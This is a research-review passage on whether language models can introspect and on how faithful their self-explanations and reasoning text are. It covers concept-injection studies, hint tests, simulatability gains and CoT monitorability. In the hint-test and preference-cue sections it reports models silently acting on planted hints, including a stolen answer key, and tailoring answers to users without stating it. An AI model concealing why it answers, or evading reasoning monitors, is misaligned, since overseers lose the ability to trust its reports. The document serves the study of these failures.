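A model can be well calibrated without examining its own internal state to find out how sure it is. A forecaster who gave each of those prediction-market questions a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual events. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure of calibration, which a model with no knowledge of language can satisfy by giving every possible text the same probability.

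A model whose confidence varies between questions could still be relying on the questions alone. Suppose it gets 95% of questions about capital cities right and 5% of those about the birthdays of obscure academics. It could learn to report 95% for capitals and 5% for birthdays, and an outsider with a record of its past results could do the same. To establish that the model uses information about its own state, researchers have to show that it predicts its successes better than such an outsider can.

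An estimate based on the type of question may be good enough for a doctor deciding whether to check an answer. It is less useful for a type of question that is new to the model, because there are no past results to learn from.

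## Experiments on whether language models can report their internal states

Besides its confidence, a model can report what it would do in a given situation, how heavily it weighed a factor in a decision, or whether something unusual is happening in its computation. Like well-calibrated confidence, such a report can be correct even if it isn't based on the state it describes. Researchers have therefore looked for questions that a model could not answer from its training or from visible text alone.

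### Two definitions of introspection

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model that helped cause the report. They call this definition lightweight because it does not require introspection to be immediate.

One of Comsa and Shanahan's cases concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely words more often. A model wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Comsa and Shanahan counted a correct judgement as introspection because the temperature had influenced the sentence, which had influenced the judgement.

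Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, find this too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person then says they have a fever, the report is accurate and partly caused by the fever, but anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. The model must learn about its state through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

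The elephant case meets the first definition but not the second, because another model that reads the sentence can make the same inference. The stricter second definition is more useful for people who want to rely on self-reports, because asking the model adds nothing to an outside check if an outsider could produce the same report from the text.

### Temperature and grammar

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models, using settings from 0 to 2. They asked the models for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one, almost regardless of the actual setting.

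A second study compared each model's judgement of its own sentence with the judgements of other models that had only the sentence and a description of the request. Neither did better than guessing, so the models had no advantage in judging themselves. Correct reports of temperature were therefore mostly lucky guesses based on style. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also concludes that the reports relied on surface cues anyone could use.

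Grammar allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure what a model has learned without asking it. A model gives every sentence a probability, and one that has learned English well should give "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) measured these probabilities in 21 open models and also asked the models directly whether sentences were grammatical. Both methods judged grammaticality accurately. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than would be expected of answers from another model with nearly identical knowledge.

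A model can therefore answer questions about grammar well from what it has learned about grammar, without using its own probabilities. The test is strict because two models that have learned nearly the same things each have little private knowledge to report. Still, neither the temperature experiments nor the grammar experiments provide evidence of privileged access.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

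Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found an advantage on a different task. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether they would continue the sequence "1, 4, 6" with an even or an odd number, or what the second character of their reply would be. The models could not write out any reasoning before predicting. The researchers then checked each prediction by asking the original question in a separate conversation.

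Without special training, the models did about as well as somebody who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on different sets of questions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by training a second model on the first model's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. In another experiment, they changed a trained model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself, and its predictions shifted to match the new behaviour.

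Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may be simulating itself. To say whether its next number would be even, it could compute the number as usual and then check it. This uses information that the second model lacks, but the model need not examine its own workings. An outsider who can run the model could also get the answer by asking the original question. On a strict reading of Song and colleagues' definition, this would remove the model's advantage, although they cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access.

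After training, a model can predict simple properties of its short answers better than an observer who has learned only from records of its behaviour. This advantage did not extend to long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

A researcher who deliberately changes a model's internal state knows what a correct report of that state should contain. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by altering the activations of Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, Lindsey's employer. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text.

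1. Lindsey asked the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and recorded its activations just before the reply.
2. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represented the concept of dust.
3. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network.
4. Lindsey added the dust pattern to the activations at one layer and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

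A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently answered yes, named the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model with a planted concept tends to write about it. If it wrote about dust first, it could infer from its own text that something had happened. Lindsey wanted evidence that the model registered its state internally before describing it, but concedes that the experiments support this only indirectly.

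At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without a planted concept. Lindsey also found that the patterns did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose right answer was no.

In one failure, after Lindsey planted "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The model reported planted concepts much more often when Lindsey explained the experiment to it. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

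Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for an explanation. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also planted a pattern representing the word in the model's activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended and explain why it had said it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. But Lindsey had planted the "intention", so a report can depend on an internal state and still give a false account of how the output came about.

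### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the planted-concept test on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The table shows the highest rates at any layer, counting only coherent replies.

| Model | Detected a planted concept | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
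| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, which was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, for example "ocean" for "river". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected that something was unusual but not what it was. The models probably named the correct concept because the injection made them more likely to say the word, since correct answers became much rarer when the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began.

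Even detection needs more controls than Lindsey used. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report a planted thought in a different model as in itself. At one of the better settings, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the correct detection rate at the same layer, so an effect remains, but only at some layers and strengths.

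In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how detection works inside Gemma 3 27B. They found that some parts of the model promote the answer "no" by default, while other parts, in earlier layers, respond to a disturbance and suppress that default. Naming the concept depended on largely different parts in later layers, which supports the separation Lederman and Mahowald found.

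After only its initial training on text, Gemma could not do the task. It claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training can also hide the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed a pattern of activity linked to refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect how a model has learned to talk about itself.

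### Anomalies in the prompt

A model that reports an injected thought could be responding to the injection or to anything out of the ordinary. Lindsey's design can't distinguish these, because the only unusual trials were those with an injected concept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept.

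Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they frequently reported an injected thought on the gaslight trials. When Singh and colleagues offered a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama's answers were close to chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injected thoughts from manipulation through the prompt. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had tested because outsiders have no access to their activations.

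A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, so a model that detects an unusual state in both cases is not entirely wrong. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without being able to tell what caused them. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the models have some access to their states, but it undermines the claim that they recognise interference with their activations in particular.

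Besides privileged access, Singh and colleagues require second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own processing, such as "my answer was a guess". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be very accurate without representing anything about itself, so researchers need evidence of how a model produces its reports as well as of their accuracy. The circuit that Macar and colleagues found is a first step. It shows that detection involves more than a general push towards answering "yes", but its early stage could still be a sophisticated version of a threshold check.

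Other tests fail at the earlier stage of showing privileged access. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked a model to predict how strongly its learned knowledge competed internally with a false statement in the prompt. Llama 3 70B was correct 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier only on the model's initial numerical codes for two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was correct 50% of the time. The model could therefore have relied on properties of the names, such as how common they are.

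### Information that doesn't reach the answer

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion weights for a more basic ability, that of reporting whether their computation had changed. The experiments altered activations without planting a recognisable concept, and each altered run had a matching unaltered run.

No model's answers reliably distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones. The largest set of trials used two models and 11,216 pairs of runs. The models' answers ranked the altered run above the unaltered one about 50.07% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

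A simple classifier reading the activations could tell with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, and 75% in Mistral 7B, whether Ferrara had altered them. A copy of Qwen trained to report such changes was right on all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. Without that training, Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, but it tended to report lower confidence when something had. When an altered run was compared with an unaltered one, the altered run had the lower confidence about 65% of the time.

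Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that models answer "no" by default, but the experiments are not directly comparable. Ferrara's models were small, the alterations did not represent a concept that a model could name, and some models often gave replies that the scoring program could not read. Ferrara's results are strong evidence against relying on small, untrained models to report such changes, but weak evidence about larger ones.

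Training can teach a model to detect these alterations. Singh and colleagues cite a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that, after training, detected 95.5% of planted patterns with no false alarms. They note that such training may install a detector for one kind of alteration rather than reveal a general capacity to introspect. That might be enough for a developer who needs to detect that kind of alteration, but it would not make the model's other claims about itself more reliable.

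### Whether a decision and its report share a cause

Of these abilities, reporting how heavily one weighed each factor in a decision comes closest to explaining an answer. Plunkett and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment, which Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as between two flats or two refrigerators. Each person had randomly chosen weights for five attributes, but the training data included only the choices.

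In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights that fitted the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Models without this training could not guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people want does not explain the result. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for kinds of choice the examples did not cover.

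One objection is that training may have stored a fact such as "this person dislikes noise", which the model later looks up, so the report need not come from monitoring the decision. Another is that an outsider could also estimate the weights from enough of the model's choices, as the researchers did.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models for signs that the decision and the report had a common cause. They trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices, but not on reporting, and compared two stages.

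| Stage of training | Match between choices and the secret weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to make the right choices well before it could describe them. The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one model from the earlier stage and one from the later stage. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the later one reported its weights accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

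The reports relied most on layer 38 in both the accurate and inaccurate models. The choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. Perhaps a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce descriptions to use it. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reports became more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

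They also tested the link by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same amount.

This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can draw on the same information as the decision. The evidence covers choices that follow a simple formula with five factors, and the similarity scores overlap too much to identify any individual model as reliable. Some accurate models had low scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models' reports may be right for reasons unrelated to how the models choose, much as a person might correctly guess the reason for a decision.

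### Training models to put activations into words

Another approach trains a language model to describe recorded activations or answer questions about them when given them as input. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) call the models they trained this way Activation Oracles. In related work, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own internal features and which parts of a computation affect others. According to Singh and colleagues, the researchers in these studies concluded that models have privileged access, because they explain their own activations better than other models can.

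Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from how the models are built. A model's layers already work with activations in its own format, while a different model first has to learn to translate them. On this account, the advantage would not show that the model observes its own states. Researchers could test this explanation by training the outside model to translate between the two formats, then checking whether any advantage remains.

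The definitions based on privileged access and second-order computation again lead to different conclusions. A model that reads its own activations more accurately than an outsider could with the same amount of computation passes Song and colleagues' test, whatever the reason for its accuracy. This is not enough to meet Singh and colleagues' further requirement, because a model can read activations supplied as input without monitoring its own processing.

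For inspecting a model, the accuracy of the descriptions matters more than the source of the advantage. One way to test accuracy is to plant a known concept and check whether the reader names it. But even an accurate description covers only what the activations contain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. For example, a reader might correctly find a patient's name in the activations of a model that recommends penicillin, even though the name had no effect on the recommendation.

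## Testing whether a model's explanations of its answers are accurate

When a user asks a model why it recommended penicillin, the reply is a self-explanation in ordinary language. Many researchers measure the accuracy of such replies by changing the question and comparing the model's new answer with its explanation of the old one, though on one view these replies aren't really explanations at all.

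### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model generates explanations by text prediction, as it does all its other output. A true explanation of an answer would have to refer to the training data, weights or activations that produced it. Sarkar argues that if the model can't consult these, its explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation still has no special link to the process that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

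Sarkar mentions the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain an answer should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer.

The argument shows that nothing guarantees a faithful self-explanation, whereas MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules it applied. It is less convincing as a proof that a self-explanation can't be faithful, because the model that writes the explanation has the same weights as the model that gave the answer and repeats much of the same computation when it processes the question again. Atkinson and colleagues found signs that a decision and an accurate report of it can draw on the same information. Reasoning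 text is a further complication because it can influence the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know all the reasons for a model's answer, but they can add one to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added features to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, to push models towards certain answers. The models' answers changed, but their reasoning text did not mention these features.

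Young's version has four steps:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it picks C.
2. In a separate run, the model receives the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another model, acting as a judge, reads the reasoning text and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

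The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint whose reasoning text acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found an overall rate of 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276 influenced answers). Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

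| What the hint tells the model | Share of influenced answers that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

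The models mentioned using a stolen answer key much more often than they mentioned deferring to a professor or to their own supposed earlier answer. Young had instead expected them to mention using subtle hints, such as the tags, least often.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

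### Newer models, and why the rates disagree

Anthropic reported for several 2025 Claude models that these tests were no longer informative because the models rarely followed hints any more. Mayne and others have cited this as a reason to find a different method.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a report on a project at Redwood Research, disputes the premise. The researchers repeated the test on thirty models, and all of them still followed hints, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them. For the newest closed models, however, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out hints that the full text mentioned.

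The same rerun shows how much the rates depend on the judge. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's more explicit hints may explain part of the difference. But when the Redwood project gave the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts to two judges, Claude 3 Opus produced a rate close to Chen and colleagues' figure, while Claude Opus 4.8 produced a much higher one. In one transcript, the model works through a contract law question and then adds that the tags confirm its answer. Claude 3 Opus classed this as relying on the hint, and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Readers can't tell from the transcript alone which judge is right, so rates from different studies are a poor basis for ranking models.

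A model can also mention a hint without stating that it acted on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model explicitly decided to tailor its answer to the user's views. They gave 15 open-weight models requests on subjects such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Information about the user's views came either in the user's message or from a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails.

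Every model stated the decision less often when it had to infer the user's views. Every model also stated it less often when the information came from a tool instead of a message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, so a missing statement does not always mean the model concealed a decision. But the results are concerning for agents, which get much of their information through tools.

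Models seem less able to use a hint silently when using it requires computation. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that the rate at which 11 models followed hints without acknowledging them was well above the baseline for simple hints, but near the baseline for hints that required computation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) adds that models often wrote out how they used a hint even when they could have worked out the hint without writing this down.

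This protection may weaken as models learn to do more without reasoning text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. GPT-6 Astra could also complete a much wider range of tasks without any reasoning text. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five measures, including faithfulness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have between them reported all five, but none reports the full set. Most of the results come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat.

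### What an unmentioned hint shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests, which check whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint placed in its prompt, don't distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. A commuter who took the train partly because of the snow and partly to finish a novel gives an incomplete explanation, but not a false one, by mentioning only the snow. Reasoning text has to leave things out because it compresses an enormous computation into a few sentences.

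Zaman and Srivastava replaced texts that had failed the hint test with three dots to see whether those texts had still contributed to the answer. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and for Llama 3.2 3B it changed up to 60%. They also took reasoning text that a model had written after seeing a hint and gave it back to the model with the hint removed from the question. The hinted answer often remained more likely than before, so the hint had influenced the answer partly through the text.

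This shows that the text affected the answer, but not that it gave the reader the right reason. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a persuasive chemical argument for B, and the argument then leads the model to answer B. The argument contributed to the answer, but a reader doesn't learn from it why the model argued for B.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

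1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

A user normally reads one explanation, and in this example nine out of ten explanations would omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that repetition barely helped with some other hints, which suggests a real difference between information the small models could report and information they couldn't. Even if that difference is real, it doesn't help a user who has only one explanation.

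Hint tests also can't detect causes that nobody thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in ordinary answers, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" with a plausible argument each time. Contradiction rates ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

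### Predicting the model's other answers

A doctor who knows why a model classified one patient as having heart disease should be better at predicting its answer for a similar patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test. A model answers a question about, say, a patient in their forties with normal blood pressure, and explains its answer. A second model then tries to predict the first model's answer about another patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it.

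The measure is called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right about 80 of 100 altered questions without the explanations and 86 with them. The gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.3, so the explanations eliminated 30% of the errors. If accuracy fell to 78% instead, the gain would be −0.1, and the explanations would have been misleading on balance. Dividing by the error rate without explanations matters because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can't improve by more than five percentage points.

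Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B's gain was 35.6%, and even a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%.

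Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

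A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it was written without special knowledge of the model. To account for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
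| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations had more predictive value than other models' explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to privileged access, but it is small. Other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, presumably because any capable model can guess which facts about a patient matter. Most of the predictive value is therefore not evidence that a model knows something about itself that an outsider doesn't.

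### Whether the two methods conflict

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a patient's file includes a note that a senior colleague suspects heart disease, and the note changes the model's answer. The model's explanation cites only the patient's age and chest pain. If these also influenced the model, the explanation will help someone predict the model's answers about younger patients or patients without pain. But it fails a hint test because it leaves out the note.

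The prediction test would detect the omission if one of the altered questions lacked the note, so a hint test resembles a prediction test with a single, carefully chosen alteration. The results differ largely because researchers choose different alterations and count different cases. Young's 69.7% can't be compared directly with the gains, because it covers only answers that a hint had changed, while the gains cover all the altered questions, including many where the answer stayed the same.

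The better test depends on what someone wants to know. A doctor who wonders how the advice would change for an older patient needs explanations that help predict the change accurately. A patient who suspects that the model reacted to their name needs a test that changes the name. If the altered questions all keep the same name, explanations could score well without revealing its influence. Both methods give average scores, so a good one doesn't show that any particular explanation is accurate.

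### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training can teach a model to use hints without mentioning them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Reinforcement learning taught it to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but it rarely mentioned them. Four alternative training methods made it mention the hints much more often.

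*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) reported an unexpected result from training a model directly on explanations. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a hint were removed, using examples produced by running the original model with and without each hint. They also trained it to keep behaving as it originally had, but its behaviour drifted anyway, so some of the training explanations became out of date.

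For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. A model that had only memorised its training would still report that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. But when the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model described its new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints on multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests.

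The explanations also matched behaviour that the model learned from other training. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without giving it explanations of those answers, and it correctly reported the effect of removing the hint 90.5% of the time. The result depended on a part of the training that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without it, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

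Guo and colleagues then altered the model's activations. Changes that shifted its answer also tended to shift its explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89). This counts against Sarkar's claim that an explanation cannot reflect the process behind an answer, at least for suitably trained models. However, the question specified which hint to consider, and each model was trained on only one narrow task. A user who doesn't already suspect the right cause would need the model to identify it unprompted, which is harder.

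*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a method that instead changes the answer to fit the explanation. A second model checks whether the explanation credits the hint, and if it doesn't, the hint can no longer determine the answer. The paper proves that this method scores 100% on the hint test if the main model always gives the same response to the same input and the second model never makes a mistake. The method could make explanations more reliable without improving the main model's self-knowledge, though in practice the second model will sometimes be wrong.

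### Proofs that need no self-report

Sarkar does not apply this criticism to checks that rely on something separate from the model, such as a citation that the user can follow. In mathematics, such a check can be complete, because proof checkers can verify every step of the formal proofs that language models now write.

Nobody needs the model's account of how it found such a proof, because the theorem would still hold even if that account were false. People do have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but they can do this without asking the model.

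A checked proof justifies an answer but doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Defeasible questions rarely allow a justification this strong, because new information can overturn a conclusion without exposing a mistake in any step. A program could confirm that "give penicillin" follows from a patient's record and a hospital's rules, much as s(CASP) does with a justification tree, but not that the record is complete or that the rules include every exception. Young makes a related point about systems that translate a question into code and run it. Their reasoning is faithful by design, but the approach doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate. For the patient with the infection, a program could fully check the dose calculation, but the choice of drug would still depend on evidence that might change.
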